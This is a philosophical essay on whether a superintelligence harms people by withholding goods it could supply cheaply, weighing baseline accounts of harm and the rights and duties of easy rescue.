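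Beckers and colleagues get different figures because they set the default utility at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. On their account, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and treatment 1 harms 16%. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 and would have survived with treatment 2. They are in the same position as Ana when she gets partial treatment and could have had the cure. Richens and colleagues object that people would normally describe treatment 1 as less effective for these patients, not as harmful to them. That seems right about the drug. It is less convincing about a doctor who could tell in advance which patients needed treatment 2, a position a superintelligence would often be in. Richens and colleagues concede that comparison with the best available treatment may be appropriate for such a doctor.

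Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, and an agent trying to minimize harm would leave patients untreated rather than give them treatment 2. Richens and colleagues instead recommend a rule that subtracts λ times the expected harm from expected utility, where λ represents how averse the agent is to causing harm. If survival is worth 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only when λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100, both above that threshold, when they apply the rule to drug doses.

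### Making duty the default action

In several of their examples, Richens and colleagues set the default according to what the agent is obligated to do. When Alice doesn't give Bob golf clubs, they take not giving as the default because she has no obligation to him, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is handing them over, so failing to do so causes a harm of 1.

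They do the same with medical care. In one case, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The default is treatment 1. Because the patient died, we know he was not among those who recover unaided, and treatment 1 would have saved 60% of the others, so the harm is 0.6. In another case, a passer-by with no duty of care decides not to treat a patient, who dies. The default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, though they accept that failing to help may still be reprehensible.

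Making "do what is owed" the default action gives the duty-based baseline. When outcomes are certain, the formula is then Jonas's in different notation. It also helps with duties of conduct, because it weights each result by how likely the owed treatment was to produce it. If a superintelligence owes Ana the cure, curing her is the default action, and giving her only partial treatment does her a harm of 0.2. A default utility of 0.9 gives the same figure, so switching from levels to actions doesn't avoid the problem about incomplete help.

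Beckers and colleagues object that, under this formula, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Imagine that a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor did nothing wrong but clearly harmed the patient. But if prescribing the recommended medicine is the default action, the harm is zero, because the formula compares the doctor's action with itself.

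Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement about which action is best. To know whether the medicine harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. This is a fair defence of the formula, but someone who thinks that harm *is* a shortfall from what a person is owed can't change the default when it gives an awkward answer. Suppose the superintelligence owes Ana the cure and provides it, but an unforeseeable reaction leaves her at 0.2, when without treatment she would have been at 0.4. On the duty-based version, the superintelligence has done her no harm. If the default utility is instead 0.9, and partial treatment would have left her at 0.7, the harm is 0.5.

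Default utilities have the opposite fault of counting too much as harm. Richens and colleagues show this with a variation on the golf clubs example. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs and keeps them. She doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Bob and would be deterred if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. To count the robbery as harm, we have to set d above Bob's utility when robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, because he is below the default and would have done better if she had given him the clubs.

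The babysitter and the neighbour who both fail to feed a hungry child raise the same problem. If the default is that the child has eaten, H1 and H2 hold for both women, since either could have given him dinner. Yet only the babysitter owed him dinner. Beckers and colleagues allow d to vary with the context, but the two women are in the same context. We could use a different default for each woman, but we would then be setting the defaults simply by what each of them owed the child. Default actions avoid this problem because each agent has her own.

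The soldier case that Richens and colleagues describe raises a different difficulty. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him. H3 doesn't help, because the soldier would have died either way. We needed the freedom to hold facts fixed in order to condemn the robber, but it also implies that people do harm when they withhold help that would have been useless.

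### Choosing the default

Neither group gives a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can affect the choice and that reasonable people can disagree about it, for example when judging whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. They regard this flexibility as a strength. The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* still leaves the factors that determine the default to future empirical and philosophical work. Richens and colleagues compare choosing a default action to choosing a control group in a clinical trial, which the researcher has to do before the statistical analysis can begin.

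The choice of default can reverse a recommendation. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at 0.5, while surgery cures him completely (1) but has a small probability p of killing him (0). If he regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, the default d is 1. Medication then does a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful if p is below 0.5. If he has got used to the medication over many years, they think 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is the better choice. This is sensible advice for a patient deciding what risks to run, but it is less attractive as an account of what others owe him, because people who get used to poor health would lose their claim to anything better.

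Beckers and colleagues also cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people made different choices between the same gambles depending on whether the setting was generally high or low in value. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may adopt a higher default in richer settings, although Rigoli and colleagues explain the result by a change in the utility function. If people do adopt a higher default, those surrounded by abundance would probably feel deprived of more, but it wouldn't follow that anyone owed them more.

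Recent work with formal definitions either takes the comparison as given or uses no default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) restates the causal account in terms of an AI agent's internal model, defining the harm the agent expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares actions in pairs and defines an action that does better on average as harming the individuals for whom it does worse. This definition helps identify who is harmed by a generally good policy, but it doesn't apply to withholding a treatment that works better on average than no treatment.

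Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a critique of such pairwise comparisons, show what can happen when the standard of comparison moves. They imagine three options for people with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die (1) and the rest stay as they are (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop a highly resistant form of the disease (2) and half are cured with side effects (5).
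- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop a less resistant form (3) and one-sixth are cured without side effects (6).

Suppose a clinic switches to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current standard of care. The clinic will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

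Sawant and Stensrud conclude that harm should be defined by average utility, which cannot produce such circles. All three options average 3.5. The circle arises because the clinic counts how many patients do worse and ignores by how much. On Richens and colleagues' measure, expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average utility, so it would be zero for each of the three pairs. The example is still a problem for duty-based baselines. A hospital often owes its patients whatever counts as standard care at the time. It could therefore do its duty at every stage, judged by the number of patients helped and harmed, and finish with a treatment that leaves most of them worse off than no treatment would have.

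## Whether a duty-based baseline explains why something is harmful

On a duty-based baseline, we have to settle what a superintelligence owes Ana before we can say whether withholding the cure harms her. This makes it hard to use the harm as a reason to think she is owed the cure. Suppose someone doubts that the superintelligence owes her the cure, and a friend replies that it must, because withholding the cure would harm her. If the doubter asks why that would be a harm, the friend has to answer that the superintelligence owes her the cure, which is the claim the doubter questioned.

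The argument from easy provision has the same problem, because it works equally well without the word "harm". If agents owe people whatever they can easily supply, a superintelligence that withholds almost any good from someone fails to give her what it owes her. With the added premise that such a failure licenses intervention, the argument reaches the same conclusion as before.

This version is shorter, but the added premise is no longer Mill's principle and looks much less secure. Courts make people repay debts and support their children, but few of us want a court to enforce a promise to help a friend move house. This weakness was harder to see in the original argument because people accept that harm permits intervention when they are thinking of injuries like broken noses, and they may not notice that "harm" now covers every unkept duty that leaves somebody worse off. Critics raise this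 objection in other debates too, as Alan Patten does against Thomas Pogge's claim that rich countries harm the global poor. It also threatens definitions of coercion that depend on what people have a right to.

### Four ways to define harm

Tahzib sorts definitions of harm with two questions. Does the definition depend on other moral commitments? And is it systematic, meaning that it comes from a general theory and not from a list of maxims or from intuition? The answers give a grid with four positions:

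| | Moralized | Not moralized |
|---|---|---|
| **Systematic** | A general theory of what people are owed defines harm (Raz) | A general account of being badly off or worse off defines harm, such as the counterfactual one |
| **Unsystematic** | A collection of moral maxims defines harm (Feinberg) | Everyday judgements about particular cases define harm |

Feinberg offers no complete theory of which setbacks are wrongful and relies instead on fifteen "mediating maxims." For example, a loss does not count as harm if the person consented to it, if it is trivial, or if it sets back only a wicked interest. Tahzib prefers a systematic theory, since a list leaves us wondering what its items have in common, but he admits that a list may be the best we can do. The choice between a theory and a list affects how much a superintelligence could be blamed for, because the maxim about trivial losses would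 excuse it for withholding the smallest goods. But the objection applies either way, since we can't defend a theory or a list by appealing to harms that it was used to identify.

Tahzib accepts this consequence. In his view, the harm principle is "shorthand" for a prior theory of what people are owed. He illustrates this with freedom of conscience. Many liberals say the state should leave people's beliefs alone because beliefs harm no one. But if harming people means denying them their due, the harmlessness of beliefs can't explain why the state should leave them alone. The explanation has to come from something like autonomy or respect for persons, and "beliefs are harmless" only states the result. Tahzib quotes the Mill scholar David Brink, who says that on such a reading of Mill, harm is the conclusion of an argument about interference, not a premise. Brink thinks this is a good reason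 not to read Mill that way, since Mill offers harm as a reason for interfering.

### Other uses of Raz's formula

If the harm principle is shorthand, it can be shorthand for many different theories. Raz argued that because a government has a duty to provide valuable options, carrying out that duty is consistent with the harm principle. Tahzib treats this argument as a template that works with other duties and the interests behind them. A paternalist can substitute a duty to protect people from their own weakness of will, for instance by making them wear seatbelts, and cite their interest in health. Carrying out that duty would then be consistent with the harm principle too, although Mill's principle was supposed to rule out coercing people for their own good. A theocrat could use a duty to suppress heresy and an interest in eternal salvation to show in the same way that the Inquisition was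 consistent with the harm principle.

Tahzib suggests that a theory may use the template only if it is at least minimally plausible, or only if it is faithful to the motivations behind the harm principle, and he thinks the Inquisition fails both tests. The duty to supply whatever one can easily supply would probably count as plausible, since most people already believe that we owe a drowning stranger an easy rescue. It is less faithful to the motivations behind the harm principle. Liberals wanted that principle so that people could run most of their lives without having to justify themselves to the state, and if refusing any easy favour is a harm, little of that freedom is left. The duty applies to any agent, including Batman if he has a spare set of golf clubs that he never uses, though we might not mind if only a superintelligence had to justify itself.

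### What a shorthand is good for

In *Harm and Criminalization*, Petersen reaches a similar conclusion about criminal law. Defenders of a harm principle need to narrow the range of harms that the state should prevent, and they use moral theory to do it. Petersen argues that moral theory can then justify what to criminalize on its own. Suppose a legislature is considering a law against withholding cheap cures. On the counterfactual baseline, withholding one makes Ana worse off by 50, but leaving someone off the guest list for a cruise also makes him worse off. So the legislators ask which refusals are wrong, and their answer determines what they criminalize.

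One might reply that not every wrong should be a crime. A man who lies to his friends about his age perhaps wrongs them, but hardly anyone would prosecute him, and the lack of harm seems to explain why. But Petersen has in mind a complete moral theory, which would guide us in every situation and so also settle which wrongs to punish. People don't agree on such a theory, however, and Feinberg defends working without one in a passage that Tahzib quotes: "Progress on the penultimate questions need not wait for solutions to the ultimate ones."

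A duty-based notion of harm can also be useful without explaining any duties. Suppose a hospital employee reads Ana's records out of curiosity, and the hospital fails to give her the partial treatment it owes her. The hospital has broken two duties to her, but only the missed treatment has lowered her welfare. Calling the missed treatment a harm of 30 distinguishes it from the privacy breach, identifies Ana as the person with the complaint, and gives some idea of what would compensate her. Tahzib mentions a comparable defence of such concepts, which is that biological descriptions help us understand living things even if chemistry or physics could in principle replace them.

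This seems to me the best reply to the objection, but it helps only once we know what the duties are. Calling something a harm can be a useful way to show who owes what to whom, but it won't persuade someone who disputes the duty. The word "harm" can also mislead. Someone who hears that a superintelligence has harmed Ana will probably suppose that it poisoned her. Tahzib thinks such confusions are common enough that we should stop using the word in moral theory, and he quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's suggestion that we "let harm go the way of phlogiston".

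Tahzib is inclined to think that systematic non-moralized accounts, such as the counterfactual one, also make the word "harm" redundant, and that harm can explain something only if everyday judgements define it. Petersen, too, regards non-moralized harm principles as redundant. If harming Ana means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, we could just say that she is worse off. But this redundancy is much less damaging than that of a duty-based account. That Ana is at 40 and could have been at 90 is a fact about her welfare, so we can offer it as a reason for thinking that someone owes her the cure, whereas the claim that someone owes her the cure can't be a reason for itself. This leaves open whether a non-moralized account of harm could support the argument from cheap provision.

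### Relying on everyday judgements

Folland defends a harm principle that doesn't depend on duties, and denies that its supporters need a complete and problem-free account of harm. As Tahzib reports her argument, other moral principles would fail if we demanded the same of them. Many philosophers believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they rarely define harm first. Fiona Woollard, who defends this belief at length, says recognizing clear cases is enough for her purposes.

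Tahzib replies that the comparison is with the wrong part of Woollard's principle. Her principle depends mainly on the difference between doing and allowing, which she spends more than seventy pages on, whereas the harm principle depends mainly on harm. If its defenders can't explain what harm is, they are in the position Woollard would be in if she couldn't explain what doing and allowing are.

Folland is surely right that a principle can be true before anyone has defined its terms. We can use the harm principle against assault and theft without a theory of harm, because almost everyone agrees that they are harmful. But refusing a cure is more like refusing an easy rescue, which Tahzib lists with offensive speech and public drunkenness among the cases on which people's intuitions conflict. So everyday judgements don't settle whether a superintelligence harms Ana by refusing to cure her,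 and they will probably help even less with goods that nobody has yet been in a position to refuse.

### Separating harm from responsibility

The counterfactual account does give a definite answer about Ana. If the superintelligence would otherwise have cured her, withholding the cure leaves her 50 worse off, whatever it owes her. The account therefore implies that withholding the cure harms her, without relying on the first two steps of the argument from cheap provision. But it also implies that someone harms a stranger if he buys the stranger a coffee, is tempted by the smell and drinks it himself. Tahzib uses this case to show that the account counts some harmless acts as harmful.

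Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, responds to such cases by distinguishing whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. We could then accept that the stranger has suffered a harm without blaming the coffee drinker. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this proposal.

If the distinction holds, it lets us explain things in a better order than the duty-based baseline does. We begin with the loss of 50 and can use its size in arguing that somebody has a duty to prevent it, but we still have to make that argument. If responsibility depended only on being able to prevent the loss, the coffee drinker would be responsible too. If it depends on having a duty to prevent the loss, we can't blame the superintelligence until we have shown that it had one. The counterfactual account makes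 it easy to say that Ana suffers a harm, but it doesn't settle what the superintelligence owes her.

Philosophers also disagree about which alternative an act should be compared with. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against Alastair Norcross, who thinks the only basic facts are comparisons between an act and its alternatives. On Norcross's view, partial treatment is worse for Ana than the cure and better than no treatment, and there is no further fact about whether it really harms her. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes instead that only some alternatives are relevant to the questions a situation raises about a person's good. We would then have to ask whether curing Ana is a relevant alternative if the superintelligence never intended to cure her.

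### Worse than nothing

The usual counterfactual comparison can also wrongly count an agent's conduct as a benefit because the agent would otherwise have done something worse. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes an owner who neglects his dog but would otherwise have abused it. Compared with the abuse, the neglect counts as a benefit. Similarly, if the superintelligence would otherwise have tortured Ana, leaving her at 40 counts as a benefit to her.

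Immerman's solution is to always use the same comparison, so that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done *nothing* to her. He applies this to a case from Norcross in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, and would have dismembered him if Knight hadn't taken anger management classes. The philosopher would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, so the choking harmed him. But Batman can keep his golf clubs without harming Robin, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman points out that this holds even if Batman gives the clubs to the Joker.

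Immerman also considers a rival close to the duty-based baseline. The rival compares what someone did with the "moral minimum", where the agent does what morality requires and no more. He objects that morality sometimes requires us to do harm. For example, a dog is about to attack a toddler, and her parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The parent did what he was obliged to do, so on this baseline the dog suffered no harm.

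Jonas's formula could handle this case because it mentions only duties *towards* the one affected. Perhaps the parent owed it to the dog not to hurt it, but his duty to the child was more important. This reply works less well for just punishment, which Immerman also mentions. If a thief deserves a year in prison, it is unclear that anyone owes him that year of freedom, but the imprisonment surely harms him. Immerman illustrates the difference between harming someone and violating a duty with two things a police officer might say. An officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" is denying that he harmed someone, while one who says that he was only doing what he was supposed to do is making an excuse.

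Suppose that a superintelligence has never had anything to do with Ana. If it refuses to cure her, she ends up at 40, as she would have if it had done nothing to her, so on Immerman's account it has not harmed her. If it gives her partial treatment, it benefits her by 30, even if it had promised her the cure. But if it stops a hospital from curing her, it harms her by 50. The account therefore distinguishes refusing to supply a good from blocking another supplier, without appealing to what Ana is owed.

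A drawback is that neglect no longer counts as harm. An owner who never feeds his dog has, in the relevant sense, done nothing to it. Immerman accepts this and argues that neglect can still be very wrong. Walking past a drowning child is far worse than accidentally stepping on a stranger's foot, although only the person who steps on the foot does harm. So refusing Ana the cure could be a terrible wrong without being a harm. To justify forcing the superintelligence to hand over the cure, someone would then need to appeal to that wrong or to the harm her illness does.

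### What doing nothing would be

Immerman's account becomes unclear when an agent is already involved in most of what happens to a person. He notices a small version of the problem himself. Two people in a room each use oxygen that the other could have breathed, so strictly speaking each does something to the other. Immerman mentions that doing nothing to someone could mean doing *virtually* nothing to her, or it could mean neither harming nor benefiting her, but he doesn't choose between these readings.

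Neither suggestion helps much if a superintelligence runs the power grid, the food supply and the hospitals. Doing virtually nothing to Ana isn't an option for it, since even switching itself off would affect her enormously. And we can't work out whether it has harmed her by comparing what it did with a situation in which it neither harmed nor benefited her, because we would already need to know how to recognize harm to identify that situation.

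Suppose that this superintelligence refuses to treat Ana, who ends up at 40. Suppose also that she would fall to 10 without its food and electricity, and that the old hospitals, which it replaced, would have given her partial treatment. There are at least four candidates for doing nothing:

| What "doing nothing to Ana" means | Ana's level | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It takes no new steps, and its other services continue | 40 | Neither harm nor benefit |
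| It stops supplying her with anything | 10 | Benefit of 30 |
| It never replaced the old hospitals | 70 | Harm of 30 |
| It leaves its normal routine running, which cures such patients | 90 | Harm of 50 |

The reading on which Ana would be at 10 is alarming because it implies that the superintelligence could make her ill, lowering her from a healthy 90 to 40, and still leave her better off than if it had done nothing to her.

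Immerman says that doing nothing covers the same period as the action we are judging, which seems to favour the first row. But the result may differ depending on whether we judge a single action or a series. In Immerman's other paper, Batman gives Robin the golf clubs and then takes them back. Taking them back harms Robin if we consider that act alone, but the two acts together leave him no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. In Ana's case, the refusal on its own may not harm her, but closing the old hospitals and then refusing her leaves her 30 worse off. Immerman leaves open how the harmfulness of a series affects the acts in it. This question matters more for a superintelligence that has run the hospitals for decades than for the golf clubs, because each refusal could follow a very long series of acts.

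Choosing a row by asking what the superintelligence ought to have gone on doing would bring back the duty-based baseline. McLeod and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this. On their needs-based account, keeping a jaguar in a zoo typically harms it because it can no longer hunt for its food. Its keepers then have a duty to feed it, which they wouldn't have towards a wild jaguar. The harm comes before the duty and helps to explain it. Similarly, a superintelligence that closed the old hospitals could have harmed people by leaving them unable to get treatment. If it left the hospitals open but had a better cure, refusing to share the cure would not by itself be a harm.

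### Shiffrin on harms and benefits

All the comparative accounts treat harm and benefit as opposite directions on one scale. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, thinks this is a mistake. Preventing or relieving a harm seems to matter more, at least presumptively, than providing an equal or even larger benefit. Raising Ana from 40 to 50 and raising someone else from 85 to 95 are both improvements of 10, so the size of the improvement alone can't easily explain why Ana should come first.

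Shiffrin's own proposal is non-comparative. Rabenberg's *Harm* quotes her description of a harm as a condition "sufficiently antithetical or foreign" to a person to cause a substantial clash or severe gulf between the condition and the person's will. Pain and disease can be harms in this sense even if they are natural and nobody could have prevented them. So Ana's illness is probably a harm whatever anyone owes her, and the superintelligence has a strong reason to relieve it. If someone at 90 has no such condition, raising her to 95 would only be a benefit, and the reason to do it would usually be weaker.

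The difference also affects what an agent may do to help. Shiffrin holds that we may often inflict a smaller harm on someone to save her from a greater one, but that it is wrong to operate on a patient without her consent merely to benefit her. Even if the patient was glad of the benefit, she could reasonably ask for compensation for the harm. On this view, a superintelligence may perform a painful operation on an unconscious Ana to save her life, but not to raise her from 90 to 95.

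Whether a condition is a harm depends partly on the society people live in. Shiffrin gives the example of deafness. It is often a harm where most people can hear, but it may have been a lesser harm, or none, in nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people commonly used sign language too. A superintelligence could also make a harmless condition harmful. If it gave nearly everyone perfect recall, and schools and employers began to rely on that, an ordinary memory might become a serious disability. Anyone the superintelligence had passed over would then suffer a harm, even though her memory was as good as ever.

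A further question is whether an agent that fails to relieve a harm has *done* harm. Shiffrin says that if I fail to relieve your suffering when I easily could, we could plausibly say that I harm you, and that you might have a claim against me. She doesn't pursue the question, because she is investigating what makes a condition harmful. She also denies that the reasons harms give us always amount to claims, since some may be too weak. So someone could agree that Ana's illness is a harm, and that the superintelligence has a strong reason to cure it, without accepting that Ana is entitled to the cure.

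## Whether low cost gives the recipient a right

Step (2) of the argument from cheap provision holds that agents owe people whatever they can supply at trivial cost. Most people who find this plausible are probably thinking of easy rescues, such as pulling a child out of shallow water, so we start with what philosophers have concluded from those cases.

### Principles of rescue

In 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they did. He relied on a principle that has two versions. The stronger version is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version is that we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so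 without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, someone walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. She ought to wade in, because the child's death would be very bad and getting her clothes muddy is insignificant.

T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is close to Singer's weaker version. On this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve another person's dire plight, when one can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Scanlon takes account of what a person has already given up in earlier rescues, so the principle doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice. Barry and Øverland defend a similar limit in *How Much for the Child?* (2012). They think that even someone who sees a child dying in front of her must ordinarily make only a moderate sacrifice, and that the cases where she must sacrifice much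 more have special features.

A superintelligence would give up almost nothing by helping, so how much a rescuer must give up hardly matters here. If Ana's condition at 40 is a dire plight, all these principles imply that the superintelligence ought to treat her. But they all concern serious trouble. Singer's principle is about preventing bad things, and he allows that someone could consistently think that making other people as happy as possible is good but not obligatory. Someone at 90 who could be at 95 is not in a dire plight, and nothing very bad will happen if she stays at 90.

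Even if we count missing an improvement as something bad, the pond case doesn't show that anyone has to provide the improvement. The case persuades us because a child is about to die. It wouldn't persuade anyone that a passer-by has to stop and teach a happy child on the bank a better way to skim stones.

Scanlon has a separate principle about helpfulness that comes closer to step (2). Suppose I discover in conversation that I have information that would save someone a great deal of time and effort in her life's main project. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to keep it from her out of indifference, when I have no compelling reason to. If so, the stranger on the train who knows of a better pension scheme may well act wrongly by keeping quiet. This principle applies even to people who are in no danger, but only when the help would be great. And even if the stranger's silence would be wrong,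 we need a further argument to show that the woman had a right to hear from him.

### Ought, duty and right

Three claims about Ana are easy to run together:

- The superintelligence ought to cure her.
- It has a duty to cure her, so refusing would be wrong.
- She has a right to the cure, so refusing would wrong *her*.

A man with a free afternoon perhaps ought to visit his old teacher, who would enjoy the company, but he does nothing wrong if he goes for a walk instead. So "ought", at least in its everyday use, doesn't always imply a duty. A duty also doesn't always imply a right, as we saw with the rich woman who could choose which poor people to help.

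Singer argues that giving to famine relief is a duty, not charity, and that people who spend the money on fashionable clothes instead are doing something wrong. He doesn't argue that the refugees have a right to the money. He quotes Thomas Aquinas, who made the stronger claim that whatever a person has "in superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor, for their sustenance. But Singer quotes him only to show that his own conclusion would not have seemed so strange in other times and places.

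Aquinas's view is the closest in Singer's article to step (2), since an agent that can supply nearly everything with little effort has a great deal in superabundance. But his reason for the right has little to do with ease. He thinks providence supplies material goods to satisfy human needs, and that property, a human arrangement, must not get in the way. The hungry therefore have a claim on the bread because it is meant to meet needs like theirs. The claim is to sustenance, which would cover Ana's treatment much more readily than raising someone from 90 to 95.

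The difference between a duty and a right matters in practice. Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) lists several consequences of her right that you not break her nose: other things being equal, she may defend herself if you try, and you should pay her medical bills if you succeed. Similarly, if Ana has a right to the cure, she can demand it, release the superintelligence from its duty, or complain on her own behalf if it refuses. The duty-based baseline needs such a right too. To get from the pond to step (2), we would have to show that the passer-by who walks on wrongs the child, and that she wrongs him because saving him was easy.

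### Henry Fonda's hand and the box of chocolates

Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, argues that a person doesn't gain a right to help just because the help is easy to give. She imagines that she is dying and that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand on her brow can save her. If Fonda is on the West Coast, it would be very nice of him to fly in, but she has no right that he do so. If he only has to walk across the room, she thinks he surely ought to and that it would be indecent of him to refuse, but that she still has no right to his touch. Otherwise she would have a right when helping was easy and none when it was hard, and she calls it "rather a shocking idea" that people's rights should fade as they become harder to respect.

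She makes the same point about property. If two brothers receive a box of chocolates as a joint present and the older one keeps them all, he treats the younger one unjustly, because half of them were his. If the box was a present to the older boy alone, he still ought to share, and Thomson calls him "greedy, stingy, callous" if he doesn't, but not unjust. Sharing is equally easy in both cases, but the younger boy has a right to chocolates only in the first, because half the box was given to him.

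In the article's best-known case, music lovers kidnap someone and connect his kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if disconnected. Thomson thinks the kidnapped person need not stay connected for nine years, or even nine months. She thinks he ought to stay if the violinist needs only an hour and staying would not affect his own health, but she denies that the violinist has a right even to that hour. She admits that many people use "right" more loosely, so that anyone we ought to help has a right to our help. She also says that complaints of callousness are different from complaints of injustice but no less grave, and that her argument about abortion doesn't depend on this distinction.

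The argument from easy provision depends on the claim that ease gives the recipient a right. If the superintelligence is like the boy who owns the whole box, keeping the cure from Ana may be callous, but her loss is zero on the duty-based baseline.

The chocolates are a good model for most of what a superintelligence could withhold, since the younger brother would enjoy a chocolate but doesn't need one. They are a worse model for Ana. Suppose the younger boy is diabetic, his blood sugar is dangerously low, and the chocolates are the only sugar in the house. Far more people would now say that he has a claim to one because he needs it more, even though giving it to him is exactly as easy as before.

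### Whether cost defeats a right that need already supports

This suggests a reply to Thomson. Perhaps a dying woman's need gives her a right to be saved by Fonda wherever he is, but the burden of crossing a continent defeats that right, so he may stay at home. Once he is in the room, nothing defeats it. His being close doesn't create her right, just as a debtor's pay rise doesn't create his debt. Thomson can't object that infringing a right is never permissible, because she thinks it can be permissible to kick a man who has a right not to be kicked, if that is the only way to save someone's life.

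Thomson's later book contains an argument that threatens this reply. Alfred will die without a new heart, and a surgeon could save him by killing a healthy young man and transplanting his heart. Suppose Alfred's need gives him a right that the surgeon save him. Thomson measures a right's strength by how bad it is for the holder to have it infringed. Alfred will die if the surgeon doesn't save him, and the young man will die if the surgeon operates, so their rights are equally strong. When equally strong rights conflict, we may toss a coin, as a driver with failed brakes could if he had to hit one of two people. But the surgeon obviously may not toss a coin between Alfred and the young man.

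Another patient, Bert, needs only a kidney. If he had a right to be saved, it would be *stronger* than the young man's right to keep both kidneys, because Bert will die without a kidney and the young man could live with one. Thomson concludes that neither patient has a right to be saved.

She recognizes that this will seem harsh when helping is easy. If a child is drowning and I can throw him a life preserver, it would be monstrous not to. But she thinks his dire need and the ease of helping are enough to explain why, without adding that he has a right to be helped.

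Her two arguments together pose a dilemma for the right to rescue. If people have the right only when rescue is easy, it fades as rescue gets harder, which she finds shocking. If they have it even when rescue is hard, it seems to be as strong as the right not to be killed.

I think a defender of the right can answer both. Against the transplant argument, he can deny that a right's strength depends only on what the holder stands to lose. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will already suspect that a right to aid is weaker than a right not to be killed, even when each holder's life is at stake. He can also say that Alfred had a right only to be saved by permissible means. Someone who lends a friend £100 has a right to be repaid, but no right that the friend rob a bank to do it.

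A defender of the right can answer the Fonda argument by describing the right so that it never fades. The dying woman has a right that anyone who can easily save her do so. When Fonda flies home, he can no longer easily save her, but her right stays the same. Thomson might say that this only rewords the idea she finds shocking, but plenty of ordinary rights have conditions. For example, a patient can have a real right to be seen by the doctor on duty without having that right against doctors who are at home.

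Our intuitions about apologies give some support to the conditional version. When respecting a right would be too burdensome, the right-holder is usually still owed something. If a flood prevents a man from driving a friend to the airport as he promised, he should call her, and he should set out if the water goes down in time. Fonda in California doesn't owe the dying stranger a phone call, which suggests that she never had a right that the distance could override. But if he were in the same room and refused to cross it, and she somehow recovered, he would surely owe her an apology, which is hard to explain if he was merely callous and did not wrong her.

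Neither version gives us step (2), though. On both, people have a right to be rescued because of what they need, and low cost matters only because it removes an obstacle or satisfies a condition. To get step (2), we would have to say that the prospect of any benefit grounds a right. But that implies that Robin always had a right to Batman's golf clubs, that Batman's fondness for golf happened to defeat this right, and that it came into force on the day Batman gave up the game, which is very hard to believe.

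The views give these results when a good is very expensive and when it is nearly free:

| Case | Ease creates a right | Need grounds a right that cost can defeat | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 40, treatment very expensive | No right | A right, but defeated | No right |
| Ana at 40, treatment nearly free | A right | A right in force | No right, but refusing is indecent |
| Someone at 90, improvement very expensive | No right | No right | No right |
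| Someone at 90, improvement nearly free | A right | No right | No right, though refusing may be mean |

The conditional version differs from the need view only in the top row, where it gives Ana no right to the treatment. The bottom row matters most for a superintelligence, which could probably supply far more improvements than rescues. Only the view that ease itself creates a right implies that a superintelligence owes people those improvements. The main support for that view is that it gives the right answer about drowning children, but the alternatives based on need give the same answer.

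### When a cost is trivial

Trivial sacrifices can add up to an enormous one. If a child fell into the pond every minute, saving the children would be a full-time job. Singer accepts that, given conditions in much of the world, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, although we should avoid wearing ourselves out and becoming less effective. Scanlon avoids this kind of conclusion by counting what a rescuer has already sacrificed.

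The same thing could happen to a superintelligence, because it would have so many people to help. Suppose each of eight billion people could use a thousand small favours a year, and each favour takes one trillionth of the superintelligence's annual resources. Any one favour would be a negligible burden, but all of them together would require eight times the resources it has.

If we judge cost one act at a time, step (2) implies that the superintelligence owes each person every one of these favours. It could not provide them all, so it would wrong most people however hard it worked. If we judge the total cost instead, it owes only as much as it can provide while the total stays trivial. That is more sensible, but it may then have to choose whom to help, and the people it passes over will be like the poor people whom the rich woman didn't choose. It could easily have done any one of them a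 favour, but none of them could claim one unless there was enough for everyone in the same position.

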